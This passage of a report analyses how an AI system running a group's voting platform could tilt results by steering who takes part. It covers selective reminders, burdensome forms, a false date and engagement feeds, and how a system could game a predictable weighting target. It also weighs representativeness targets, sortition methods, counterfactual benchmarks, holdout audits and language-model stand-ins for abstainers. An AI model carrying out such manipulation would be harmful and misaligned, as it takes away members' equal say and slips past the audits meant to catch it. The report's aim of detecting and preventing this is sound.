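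Keeping people on the roll for some time after they leave would help, as would letting someone other than the AI system decide who can join. The group could also close the roll before anyone knows what the next vote will be about, so the system can't tell which members to attract. Closing the roll early is less useful for recurring questions, such as how strictly to moderate the forum, because the system can learn which kinds of members tend to vote for the easier policy.

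## Representativeness targets

Even with a fixed roll, an AI system can influence who votes, and making everyone vote is rarely practical. A group could instead let people stay away but set a *representativeness target*, which requires participants to match the eligible body on stated characteristics, such as age, region or education. A platform can update the target as people join, and can check it without knowing what anyone thinks of A and B.

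### Random selection, quotas and weighting

The simplest way to meet a target is to choose participants at random. If everyone chosen agrees to serve, the participants will resemble the eligible population in every respect, apart from chance differences. Because many people decline, organizers add quotas, such as 20 to 23 places out of 100 for people with a college degree.

A platform can also let anyone vote and adjust the count afterward. *Weighting* makes votes count for more when they come from groups with lower turnout. Suppose 400 of 500 younger members prefer A, but only 200 of 500 older members do. If 20% of the younger members and 80% of the older ones vote, B wins by 260 to 240. To give each age group half of the total weight, the platform counts each younger member's vote as 2.5 votes and each older member's as 0.625. A then wins by 300 to 200, the same split as among all eligible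 members.

Weighting works here because turnout depends only on age. Within each age group, A's and B's supporters vote at the same rate.

### When turnout is representative

In *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, Kaplow and Kominers (2020) analyse a simple model of a large election. Each person has a preferred outcome *x*, a cost of voting *C*, and a benefit *D* from the act of voting itself, such as the satisfaction of doing their duty. People vote if *D* is greater than *C*. The model ignores the chance that a single vote will decide the result, which one estimate put at about 1 in 60 million for the 2008 US presidential election.

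In the 2024 revision of the paper, they prove two results that mark the extremes. If *x* is independent of *C* and *D*, turnout is representative however low it is. Knowing that someone's benefit exceeds their cost then reveals nothing about their opinion, so voters have the same mix of opinions as everyone else. Any rule that depends only on each option's share of the vote returns the same verdict as it would under full turnout. (A rule that requires a minimum turnout isn't of this kind.)

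If nothing restricts how *x* is related to *C* and *D*, the participants can have any distribution of opinion at all. The proof shows how to produce it. Let *e*(*x*) be the share of the eligible body that prefers *x*, and *g*(*x*) the share wanted among participants. The turnout of people who prefer *x* then has to be proportional to

*g*(*x*) / *e*(*x*)

In the running example, 60% of the eligible body prefers A. For that share to fall to 40% among participants, B's supporters have to turn out at 2.25 times the rate of A's, because (0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6) = 2.25. If 40% of A's supporters and 90% of B's participated, for example, B would win by 360 to 240.

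A platform can affect both *C* and *D*. A longer form increases the effort of voting (*C*), while the friends' faces in Facebook's election-day message probably increased the benefit (*D*). A system that can make such changes for only one side can move a vote from the first result toward the second without changing anyone's *x*.

The level of turnout is a poor guide to how closely a vote's result matches people's actual support. Kaplow and Kominers show that adding random variation to people's costs and benefits of voting makes those who vote more representative in the limit, while pushing the turnout rate toward 50%. For example, suppose 60% of people support A, and the net benefit of voting follows a bell curve with an average of 1 for A's supporters and 0 for B's. With a standard deviation of 1, about 70% of people vote and A gets 72% of the vote. With a standard deviation of 4, turnout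 falls to 56%, and A's share falls to 64%, which is closer to its actual support.

A reform can also leave turnout almost unchanged while altering who votes. Kaplow and Kominers discuss a study of postal voting in Switzerland. Postal voting made it easier to vote but removed some of the social pressure to be seen at the polls, and turnout barely rose. Convenience probably mattered most to busy people and social pressure to people in small communities, so the mix of voters may have changed considerably.

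### Measuring the error

Between these extremes, it is useful to know how far a given pattern of participation moves the result. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, gives an exact formula:

participants' average − eligible body's average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the eligible body that takes part, *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion in that body, and *ρ* is the correlation between taking part and opinion. The standard deviation is largest when people are evenly divided. The correlation is negative if A's supporters are less likely to take part than B's.

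The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The difference between the two averages equals the covariance of participation and opinion, divided by *f*. That covariance is *ρ* times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of participation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing this by *f* gives the formula's square root, √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

When the platform reminds only B's supporters, 620 of the 1,000 people vote, so *f* is 0.62 and the square root is about 0.78. Scoring A's supporters as 1 and B's as 0 gives a *σ* of about 0.49, and *ρ* is about −0.30. The product is −0.116, the same fall of 11.6 percentage points as before. Without the reminders, both sides vote at the same rate, so *ρ* is zero and there is no error.

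Random selection keeps *ρ* small. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the typical size of *ρ* is then proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the population size. For a population of 1,000, that is about 0.03, so the selective reminders produce a correlation nearly ten times larger than chance normally would.

In a large population, a correlation that looks negligible can do great damage. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the figures for survey data on the 2016 US presidential election. The data covered 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, and the correlation between responding and voting for Donald Trump was about −0.005. A random sample of *n* people has about the same error if

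*n* ≈ *f* / ((1 − *f*) *ρ*²)

which here is about 400. The other 99.98% of the responses added nothing to the accuracy of the estimate.

Low turnout doesn't create the error. If B's supporters vote at 1.6 times the rate of A's, A's share falls by 11.6 points whether turnout is 62% or 6.2%. But at 6.2% turnout *ρ* is only −0.06, so someone who judged the vote by the correlation alone could easily dismiss the problem.

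An auditor usually can't calculate *ρ*, because that requires the eligible body's true average. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes a case in which researchers had that average, because they could compare surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official US records. Their results are in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). A group that votes to find out what it prefers has no such records. It can only check whether participants match the eligible body on known characteristics, and hope that they also match on opinion.

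That hope can fail even when a pollster selects respondents carefully. In *sample matching*, the pollster draws a random sample of the population on paper, then finds willing respondents with similar characteristics. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examined such a poll for the 2024 US presidential election. States with bigger samples had bigger errors in predicting Trump's vote share, the opposite of what random sampling would produce.

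### Meeting the target and losing the majority

A system can exploit the same weakness on purpose. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people are younger and 500 are older, and each age group contains 300 supporters of A and 200 of B. The system arranges for 250 people from each group to take part, 120 for A and 130 for B. The participants have the same age split as the eligible body, but B wins by 260 to 240.

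The earlier weighting example had the same raw count:

| What turnout depends on | Younger votes for A and B | Older votes for A and B | Raw result | Result weighted by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 and 20 | 160 and 240 | B by 260 to 240 | A by 300 to 200 |
| Opinion | 120 and 130 | 120 and 130 | B by 260 to 240 | B by 260 to 240 |

In the bottom row, 40% of A's supporters and 65% of B's supporters vote in each age group. Each age group already casts half of the votes, so weighting by age changes nothing. Participation is uncorrelated with age, but its correlation with opinion is −0.24.

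A system that chose the participants itself, as it might in a scheme like Freedman's jury, could go much further. It could fill the 250 places in each age group with all 200 of that group's B supporters and only 50 A supporters, and B would win by 400 to 100.

Adding characteristics makes this harder if they help to predict opinion. If everyone with the same age, job, region and education agreed about A and B, matching all four in combination would also match opinion. But eight characteristics with four possible values each can combine in 65,536 ways, far more than a panel has seats. Organizers therefore usually set quotas on each characteristic separately, and quotas for women and for young people don't guarantee that the panel includes any young women.

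### Correcting for who volunteers

Citizens' assemblies routinely face this problem, because typically only 2% to 5% of the people they invite are willing to take part. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta et al., 2020) proposes a correction for sortition, the selection of decision-makers by lot. If person *i* volunteers with probability *q<sub>i</sub>* when invited, the method chooses that person from the volunteers with a probability proportional to 1/*q<sub>i</sub>*. A volunteer who had a 1% chance of volunteering is then four times as likely to be chosen as one who had a 4% chance. This offsets the difference in their chances of volunteering, so everyone in the population has nearly the same chance of serving.

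Nobody observes *q<sub>i</sub>* directly, and organizers know the characteristics only of people who accept. The researchers therefore compared the volunteers with a general survey of the population. In their model, someone volunteers only if a series of weighted coins all come up heads, one for a baseline willingness and one for each characteristic:

*q<sub>i</sub>* = *β*<sub>0</sub> × the product of *β* over the person's characteristics

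They tested the method on Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly of 110 people in 2020. The invitations reached about 60,000 people, of whom 1,715 volunteered. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer. After the method corrected for these differences, every group's expected number of seats was within one seat of its proportional share.

The researchers also simulated a population of 60 million. Their method gave people nearly equal chances of serving, while the method organizers used at the time gave some people less than half their fair chance and others 1.3 times their fair chance. But the researchers treated the estimated *q<sub>i</sub>* as correct, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when the estimates are wrong.

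In the age example, estimates based on age would be wrong. They give everyone a 50% chance of taking part, when the true figures are 40% for A's supporters and 65% for B's, so the method would make no correction. It is designed for cases where people stay away because of traits such as age, and it fails if a system persuades people to take part or stay away based on their views.

### Lying to get a seat

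Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie about their characteristics. Suppose a panel of 30 must have 29 urban members and one rural member, and the pool contains 30 urban volunteers and 270 rural ones. An urban volunteer has a 97% chance of a seat, while a rural volunteer has less than a 0.5% chance. A rural volunteer who claims to live in a city raises that chance to 94%.

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, found that the selection method affects both how easily people can manipulate selection and how fairly the chances are shared. Leximin, a widely used method, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible. It does little to limit the other chances, so someone who guesses which kind of person the panel is short of can sometimes make their selection certain. The opposite method, Minimax, limits the highest chance but often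 leaves many volunteers with no chance at all.

Baharav and Flanigan's alternative, Goldilocks, minimizes

highest chance / average chance + *γ* × average chance / lowest chance

where *γ* determines how much the lowest chance matters. If the average volunteer has a 10% chance, the luckiest 30% and the unluckiest 5%, the score is 3 + 2 = 5 when *γ* is 1. When *c* volunteers collude in a pool of *n* that contains many people of every kind, none of them can raise their own chance by more than roughly √*c*/*n*. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks did nearly as well as Leximin on the lowest chance and nearly as well as Minimax on the highest.

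Researchers also tested whether organizers could make the selection public. The organizers would publish an anonymized list of, say, 1,000 possible panels and draw one in a live lottery. Each volunteer could count how many panels they were on. This would stop a system from secretly filling the seats with B's supporters after the list was published, but it wouldn't reveal whether the system had influenced who volunteered.

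### Choosing among all possible panels

Many different lotteries can give each volunteer the same chance of a seat. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose making the choice of panel as random as the quotas allow. Their method, MaxEntropy, gives every panel that meets the quotas an equal chance. Drawing people at random and starting again until a panel meets the quotas would be equivalent but take far too long in practice, so the researchers instead count the possible panels efficiently and use that count to draw one. The program drew a panel for 78 of the 86 real selection problems they tried, nearly all of them within 20 minutes.

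Their most relevant experiment tests whether a panel also represents groups that have no quota. They removed the quotas for one characteristic at a time, ran each selection method, and calculated how often the resulting panel met the missing quotas anyway. Methods such as Leximin, as organizers currently run them, draw from a fairly short list of panels. For many of the removed characteristics, no panel on the list met the quotas, so the chance of meeting them was zero. MaxEntropy generally did better. So did a version of Leximin that kept each person's chance of selection but spread it over as many panels as possible, which suggests that the short list causes the problem.

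MaxEntropy is less fair to individuals than Leximin. Across the 47 problems that all the methods could handle, the lowest chance any volunteer had of being selected averaged 3.4% under MaxEntropy and 8.0% under Leximin.

de Azevedo and Gölz also consider *composition manipulability*, which sounds like a measure of the gap this report examines but is narrower. It is the largest number of seats, on average, that a group of *c* colluding volunteers can gain for people with some characteristic by misreporting their own. In symbols, it is the maximum of

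Σ (*π*′<sub>*i*</sub> − *π<sub>i</sub>*), summed over everyone who truly has the characteristic

where *π<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s chance of a seat if everyone is honest and *π*′<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance after the lies. The maximum covers every possible group of *c* volunteers, every lie they could tell and every characteristic with a quota. If the pool has enough volunteers of the right kinds, MaxEntropy limits this to the widest gap between a minimum and maximum quota, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows.

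The definition takes the pool of volunteers as given. If selective reminders produce the pool of 240 A supporters and 260 B supporters from the age example, nobody has lied, so the definition has nothing to measure. A lottery that is fair to these volunteers and randomly selects 50 younger and 50 older people will still reproduce the manipulation, because the panel will have 48 supporters of A and 52 of B on average.

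### Targets on opinion

Matching on age can miss a difference of opinion, so a group might match on opinion. A platform that already knew how many people prefer A and B wouldn't need the vote, but a group can use a related opinion instead. Baharav and Flanigan mention quotas for right-leaning voters, and Climate Assembly UK had quotas for how concerned people were about climate change.

That assembly shows why such a target is useful and why it is hard to meet. People who were not at all concerned should have had 6.5 of the 110 seats, based on their share of the population, but only four volunteered. Flanigan and colleagues therefore left this characteristic out of their main analysis. The figures imply that only about one in 900 of the unconcerned people who received an invitation volunteered, compared with one in 35 overall. Organizers would have needed to reach nearly 100,000 people, rather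 than 60,000, to get 6.5 unconcerned volunteers on average.

A shortage like this also gives dishonest volunteers their best chance of selection. Someone who claims not to be concerned about climate change is almost certain of a seat, and opinions are harder to verify than ages. The population figures may also be skewed, because they usually come from a survey that people with some opinions may be less likely to answer. If the AI system runs that survey, it can influence the target as well as the vote.

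Opinions also change, so a target based on last year's survey could give too many seats to a view that people have since abandoned for good reasons. Updating the survey avoids this, but then a system that persuades people would also change the target. The group therefore still needs a constraint on persuasion.

### Who chooses the characteristics

The choice of characteristics can decide the result. In the evening session case, B wins 200 to 180 without the session, because only 30 of the 300 shift workers, all of whom prefer A, turn out. If the platform weights by shift work, each shift worker's vote counts as 10 votes and everyone else's as 2. A then wins 600 to 400. If it weights by age instead, and shift workers have the same mix of ages as everyone else, B still wins.

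Whoever picks the characteristics after seeing the votes can therefore pick the winner. Even if the platform chooses shift work in advance for a good reason, weighting by it gives 30 people almost a third of the total weight. If 20 of B's 200 voters falsely claimed to work shifts, B would win by about 502 to 498.

De Azevedo and Gölz argue that MaxEntropy leaves organizers no discretion beyond the quotas, which they already have to justify. That is an advantage over a method whose details can favour some panels for no stated reason. But it makes the choice of quotas more important, and a platform or AI system that benefits from B shouldn't make that choice.

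An auditor could also adapt the held-out quota test by choosing some characteristics before the vote, keeping them hidden from the system, and checking afterward whether participants matched the eligible body on those too. A system that selected people by opinion while balancing their ages would often produce a mismatch in education, occupation or region. Finding no mismatch would be weaker evidence, since the auditor might have chosen characteristics that don't predict opinion.

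### Would a representative vote give a better result?

Kaplow and Kominers caution that more representative turnout need not produce better outcomes. Majority rule gives strong and weak preferences equal weight, some voters know more than others, and campaigns can manipulate what people want. Suppose each of A's 600 supporters would gain one unit of well-being if A won, while each of B's 400 supporters would gain three if B won. A would win a representative vote, producing a total gain of 600 instead of the 1,200 from a B victory. If people with more at stake were more likely to vote, turnout would be unrepresentative, but B might win.

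This doesn't excuse selective reminders, because the forum system would send the same reminders if B's supporters hardly cared. But the caution does mean a group should justify a target by its members' claim to an equal say, not by assuming that participants who match the membership will choose the better policy.

Burdens on participation can also make participants unrepresentative without making them wiser. Kaplow and Kominers give the example of a committee that designs a laboratory. If the people willing to serve are those who care most about the building's appearance, they may design a beautiful laboratory that is bad for research.

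### The six test cases

The table shows the six test cases after weighting. It assumes that age is unrelated to both opinion and how people respond to the platform. Except for the evening session, everything the platform does affects A's shift workers and A's other supporters equally.

| Case | Votes for A and B | Winner if weighted by age | Support for A if weighted by shift work |
|---|---|---|---|
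| Universal reminder | 312 to 320 | B | 52.9% |
| Evening session | 300 to 200 | A | 60.0% |
| Selective reminder | 300 to 320 | B | 52.3% |
| Long form | 198 to 200 | B | 53.2% |
| False date | 180 to 200 | B | 51.7% |
| Engagement feed | 192 to 200 | B | 52.7% |

Weighting by age never changes the winner, but weighting by shift work makes A win every time, because shift workers all prefer A and the platform restores their full share of the vote. A then wins even without the evening session, though shift workers would still have good reason to want it. In the false date case, A's win doesn't make up for the deception, which still kept 120 people from voting. A target covers only who took part, so a group also needs a rule about how the platform treats its members.

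The engagement feed result depends on which membership list the platform uses. The table is based on a list from before A's supporters left. If the platform uses its current list, the people who left no longer count and the remaining members all vote at the same rate, so B wins 200 to 192 even with weighting.

The table also assumes that the system doesn't adapt to the target. Suppose the system can predict that the platform will weight by shift work, and gives the long form only to A's supporters who don't work shifts. If 71 of the 150 such supporters who would have voted give up, A still leads the raw count by 229 to 200. But weighting transfers their share to the other voters who don't work shifts, most of whom prefer B, and B wins by about 502 to 498. Without weighting, the system would have to keep 101 of A's supporters from voting for B to win. A target the system can predict may therefore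 make manipulation easier. The group could have someone independent choose the characteristics before the vote and keep them sealed until it closes, so that neither the system nor anyone who has seen the votes can choose them to suit a result.

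## Counterfactual-turnout benchmarks

A representativeness target fails if nobody picks the characteristics that matter. A *counterfactual-turnout benchmark* can avoid the need to pick any by comparing the participants with the people who would have taken part if the system had behaved differently. However, somebody still has to say what the system should have done instead, and nobody can observe who would then have taken part.

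### Three benchmarks

A benchmark can ask any of these questions about a vote:

- **No action:** Who would have taken part, and which policy would have won, if the system had done nothing?
- **Equal treatment:** Who would have taken part, and which policy would have won, if the system had treated every eligible person alike?
- **Full turnout:** Which policy would have won if every eligible person had voted?

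In the vote among 1,000 people, A would win by 300 to 200 without reminders, by 480 to 320 if everyone got one, and by 600 to 400 at full turnout. The selective reminders make B win instead, so they fail all three benchmarks.

A group can use a benchmark as a warning, for example by repeating the vote if the benchmark gives a different winner. It can also have the system act on the benchmark's result instead of the actual one, so that the system has nothing to gain by changing who votes.

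### Serving a verdict the system can't change

Armstrong and colleagues offer a general method for removing the gain from manipulation. In their envelope example, the method changes the agent's goal from whatever the envelope will contain in an hour to whatever it *would have* contained if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but its message is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

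To apply this, the designer picks a default policy, *π*<sub>0</sub>. For each possible world *μ*, the designer considers every history *h* that the default could lead to, and which reward function *R* the learning process would settle on after it:

P(*R* | *μ*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h* | *π*<sub>0</sub>, *μ*) P(*R* | *h*)

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in this formula. The correct reward function therefore depends only on facts about the world, which makes the process uninfluenceable.

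In a vote, the default might be to send everyone one reminder. Let *P*(*π*<sub>0</sub>) be the people who would then take part and *x<sub>i</sub>*(*π*<sub>0</sub>) the input each would give. The system serves

verdict = *F*(*x<sub>i</sub>*(*π*<sub>0</sub>) for every *i* in *P*(*π*<sub>0</sub>))

If A would win under the default, the forum system scores 0.6 whether or not it reminds B's supporters. Persuading people doesn't raise its score either, because the formula also uses the inputs people would have given under the default. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific method would have a similar effect if the designer classed participation as delicate.

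Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in the small grid where an agent can ask either parent about its career. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| What the agent knows in advance | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
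| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother only to make "banker" official, then walks back for the money. The counterfactual agent already knows what she would say and goes straight to the money. In the second row, only the counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope.

These scores favour the counterfactual agent because they measure success by the same default that defines its goal. If the researchers had counted the father's answer as correct, medicine would have been the right career in the first row. The agents also had the exact probability of each combination of answers, whereas a real system would have to estimate how people would vote.

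The first row would be troubling in a vote. A counterfactual agent that is sure of the answer doesn't ask the question, so a system sure that A would win could carry out A without a vote. The group would have to require the vote separately. Even then, B might win the count by 320 to 300 and the system might still carry out A, because A would have won without the reminders. Members would need good reason to trust whoever made that calculation.

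### The benchmarks disagree

Suppose 600 people prefer A and 400 prefer B, but turnout is 30% among A's supporters and 50% among B's. B wins by 200 to 180. A reminder would raise turnout to 60% on either side. Under the equal-treatment benchmark, everyone gets a reminder, and A wins by 360 to 240. The table shows whether each action produces the same winner as each benchmark.

| What the system does | Votes for A and B | No action (B wins) | Equal treatment (A wins) | Full turnout (A wins) |
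|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 to 200 | Same | Different | Different |
| Reminds everyone | 360 to 240 | Different | Same | Same |
| Reminds only A's supporters | 360 to 200 | Different | Same | Same |
| Reminds only B's supporters | 180 to 240 | Same | Different | Different |

The no-action benchmark flags the universal reminder, although the reminder's result meets the full-turnout benchmark. The full-turnout benchmark also flags a system that does nothing.

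Comparing only the winners misses some selective reminders. Reminding only B's supporters passes the no-action benchmark because B would have won anyway, and reminding only A's supporters passes the other benchmarks because A would have won under them. Comparing vote shares detects both. Reminding only B's supporters lowers A's share from 47.4% with no reminders to 42.9%, and reminding only A's supporters raises it to 64.3%, compared with 60% if everyone gets a reminder.

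Equal treatment is also ambiguous. Reminding nobody treats everyone alike, and then B wins. The designer therefore has to specify which equal treatment is the benchmark, and in this example that choice decides the result.

The no-action benchmark takes existing turnout as its baseline, even if turnout is unequal enough for a minority to win without interference. A candidate with 45% support wins a two-candidate election if turnout is above about 85% among their own supporters and 69.5% among the opponent's, by the condition in *Marine Le Pen can breach her glass ceiling* (2017). *How a minority can win* (Landgren, Juul and Strogatz, 2021) simulates one way such gaps arise. Voters in the simulation look at what their neighbours prefer and stay home if they feel sure that their side will win or that it will lose. In some networks, the minority's candidate wins.

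The full-turnout benchmark removes these gaps but overrides people's choice to abstain. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) points out that people often have legitimate reasons to abstain, and that abstaining can send a powerful message. The benchmark also ignores how much people care. According to *Voter Turnout and Preference Aggregation*, voluntary voting gives extra weight to people who find it easy to vote and to people with intense preferences. A group might want to remove only the first kind of extra weight, but full turnout removes both.

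### Estimating the effect with a holdout

The standard way to learn what would have happened without an action is to withhold it from a randomly chosen group, called the *holdout*. Random selection should make the holdout resemble everyone else, so any difference in turnout beyond chance is an effect of the action. Turnout in the holdout estimates the no-action benchmark if its members get nothing, or an equal-treatment benchmark if they all get the same reminder. No holdout can estimate full turnout, because withholding a message doesn't make anyone vote.

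A holdout has to be large to detect a small effect. If turnout is *p* and the effect is *d*, the number of people needed in each arm of the experiment is about

*n* = 2.8² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At 50% turnout, detecting a one-point change takes about 39,200 people per arm, or 78,400 in all.

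That would show whether turnout changed but not whether the change favoured B. To test whether it did, an auditor has to compare the action's effect on A's supporters with its effect on B's, which requires four groups, one with and one without the action for each side. The estimate contains the random error of four turnout figures instead of two, so each group needs twice as many people as in a two-group comparison for the same precision.

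| Size of effect | People per arm, to detect a change in turnout | People per cell, to detect a difference between two equal sides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 784 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 78,400 |
| 0.39 points (Facebook, 2010) | 257,700 | 515,500 |

Detecting a one-point difference between the sides therefore takes about 313,600 people. In a group of 1,000, with half of each side in the holdout, an auditor could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. The auditor could catch reminders that raise turnout by 30 points on one side, but would almost certainly miss a 2.2-point increase among B's supporters. When 510 people prefer A and 490 prefer B, that increase is enough to reverse the result.

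With a small group, an auditor can therefore miss an effect, even one that decided the vote. Combining results from many votes helps if the system behaves the same way in each, but not if it interferes only once, in a close vote that matters to it.

Somebody other than the system has to randomly select the holdout group and enforce the holdout, because a system that may not send someone a reminder could still reach them through their feed. Holdouts also leave some people without a useful message. If a reminder raises turnout by one percentage point, withholding it from 39,200 people loses about 392 votes, though random selection spreads the loss across both sides.

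### Secret ballots and talkative friends

To fill the four cells, an auditor needs to know which side each person is on, but public voting records don't show this. *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (Hartig, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) used US voter files to check who had voted but had to ask people whom they had voted for. An auditor could also predict each person's side, but wrong predictions mix the two sides and make a selective effect look smaller.

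A platform that runs its own vote can do better by counting the holdout's ballots separately. Suppose it puts a random half of the 1,000 people in the holdout, and the system reminds B's supporters in the other half. On average, the holdout votes for A by 150 to 100, and the other half votes for B by 160 to 150. A's share is 60% in the holdout and 48.4% in the other half, and the difference would be statistically significant about four times in five. The counts don't reveal anyone's ballot as long as both are large. The gap combines persuasion with changes in who voted, and separating them would require asking people beforehand what they think.

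The group could even count only the holdout's votes. That would apply the counterfactual method without a model of what people would have done, since the system never acted on these voters. But the other half would have no say, and chance would affect the result more. In the vote with 510 people for A and 490 for B, the chance that B wins without manipulation would rise from 26% to about 36%.

All these comparisons assume that the action doesn't affect the holdout. On a social platform it usually will, because people in the holdout have friends outside it. Bond and colleagues estimated that most of the extra voters in Facebook's 2010 experiment voted because a close friend had received the message. A simple comparison of people who did and didn't get the message would have missed them, because both groups had friends who got it.

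An auditor can reduce this problem by holding out whole communities, such as towns or sections of a forum, so that most of a person's friends are in the same arm. But people in the same community often behave alike, so each additional person adds less information. If communities have 100 members and the correlation in turnout within a community is 0.05, the sample has to be about six times as large (1 + 99 × 0.05). Detecting a one-point change in turnout then takes about 233,000 people per arm.

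### When a platform has no "off" state

Doing nothing is easy to define for a reminder, but much harder to define for a feed, which has to show posts in some order, or for a ballot, which has to have a length and a closing time. A designer could compare an engagement feed with a chronological feed, a random one or last year's version, and these comparisons may lead to different conclusions.

In the engagement feed test case, for example, the benchmark might be last year's feed. If that feed had already driven the same people away, B also wins 200 to 192 under the benchmark, so the comparison shows no effect. Carroll and colleagues also had to choose a benchmark, and they used random recommendations to define how preferences would change "naturally".

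A holdout doesn't solve this, because the people in it have to see something too. It also starts too late if a system has run a forum for five years and already influenced who joined, who left and who became friends. Switching the system off for some members today shows what they would do now without it, but not what the forum would have become if the system had never run it.

The designer therefore has to set the default as a rule before anyone knows which default favours which side. A plain chronological feed and a two-minute form for everyone would be defensible, even though neither is "natural". If the developer or the system picks the default afterward, it can pick one that produces a favourable verdict.

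### What would happen if everyone voted?

Full turnout avoids the problem of the "off" state because it doesn't depend on what the system did. But it requires finding out what absent people want, which political scientists have tried to do for real elections in several ways.

Brunell and DiNardo (2004) inferred how non-voters would have chosen in US presidential elections from 1952 to 2000 from the votes of similar people. Their method assumes that a 28-year-old white woman from Vermont who stayed home would have voted like other such women who turned out. Citrin, Schickler and Sides (2003), in *What if Everyone Voted?*, used exit polls and census data for Senate elections. They found that non-voters were generally more Democratic than voters, but few races were close enough for that to change the outcome. Schickler told WUWM (2018) that the average shift was one or two points toward the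 Democrats, enough to change the result of an election as close as the 2000 presidential contest.

*If Everyone Had Voted, Would Bubba and Dubya Have Won?*, by Sides, Schickler and Citrin, found little evidence that universal turnout would systematically change who won the presidential elections from 1992 to 2004 or what policies followed. The gap varied by state and was consistently large in a few, such as Texas. The Economist's *The silent near-majority* (2019) estimated a bigger effect. In its model, universal voting would typically give Democrats about 50 more electoral votes, enough to reverse the 2016 result.

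By contrast, when Hartig and colleagues asked non-voters whom they would have supported in the 2024 election, 44% said Donald Trump and 40% said Kamala Harris. Trump won the popular vote by 1.5 points, and OPB's *Trump still would have won in 2024 even if everyone had voted* (2025) reports that he would have won by 48% to 45% at full turnout. Good Authority's *Trump also captured the support of those who stayed home* (2025) used a different survey and estimated that his margin would have grown to 2.6 points. Yet the same non-voters preferred Democratic candidates for the House and Senate by 50% to 48%.

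The way absent people lean can change from one vote to the next, so a group can't learn it once and correct for it. According to Good Authority, non-voters favoured the Democrat by 20 points in 2012, 7 in 2016 and 5 in 2020, then favoured Trump by 4 in 2024. Estimates for the same election also differ. Hartig and colleagues put the Democratic lead among non-voters in 2020 at 11 points rather than 5. About a third of eligible voters did not vote that year, so the six-point difference changes the estimated full-turnout margin by about two points.

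The studies covered ordinary abstention, so their methods are risky when a system has chosen who votes. In the earlier example where the system balanced turnout across age groups, 120 of A's supporters and 130 of B's voted in each group. If an auditor assumes that absent people have the same preferences as voters in their age group, the full-turnout estimate is a B victory by 520 to 480, although the true preferences are 600 to 400 for A. Asking absent people directly avoids this assumption, but people who ignore a vote may also ignore a survey.

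### Language models as stand-ins for abstainers

Researchers have begun to fill in missing votes with language models, which predict how a person would vote from a description of that person. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared such predictions with human votes in US presidential elections and in a participatory budgeting programme in Aarau, Switzerland. The models matched individual voters 84.5% of the time in the two-candidate US elections. In Aarau, where people chose among many projects, the average match was 5.7% for the actual vote and 28% for a survey held before it.

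The researchers also tested whether stand-ins could bring the result of a low-turnout vote closer to the result with everyone voting. From a group of 252, they removed 126 people whose answers suggested that they were likely to abstain, such as those with little interest in politics, and put models in place of 94 of them. These stand-ins restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the full result than stand-ins for randomly chosen people did. The benefit was greater under proportional rules such as equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. Majumdar and colleagues think stand-ins would be inappropriate for people who abstain deliberately.

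A model that is usually right about individuals can still be badly wrong about groups. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict the votes of people in large US election surveys. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of votes correctly and missed the overall Democratic share by only 3.1 and 1.4 points. But both overestimated Democratic support among Native American voters by more than 13 points, though the data included only 89 such voters. Claude also underestimated Democratic support among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points across the three elections studied.

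The obvious remedies didn't reliably reduce Claude's errors. Asking again didn't help because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for over 99% of people. Telling Claude not to under-represent a voter's racial or ethnic community raised its error for Native American voters in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Leaving education out of the description cut Claude's largest error for any education group by 64%, but leaving out race moved its estimate of Democratic support among Black voters from nearly correct to 18.5 points too low.

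These accuracy figures come from people who voted. Qi and colleagues excluded non-voters, and the likely abstainers whom Majumdar and colleagues replaced had actually taken part. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), which tests voting advice on a German survey, kept only the respondents who reported voting (6,022 of 7,337), because non-voters cast no vote to compare with the model's recommendation. The models may be less accurate about real abstainers, and researchers can check this only against what abstainers say they would have done.

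Benchmarks also depend on how a model estimates whether each person will vote. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) asked models for two probabilities for each person in a Czech survey, that of voting and that of choosing each party if they voted. They multiplied the two to get the person's contribution to each party's total. In principle, an auditor could use the same model for every benchmark, setting everyone's chance of voting to 1 for the full-turnout benchmark, or to its estimated value without reminders for the no-action benchmark. But the smallest model they tested, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61% of people a zero probability of voting, so an auditor using its turnout estimates would leave most people out of the count.

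### Letting the system supply the missing votes

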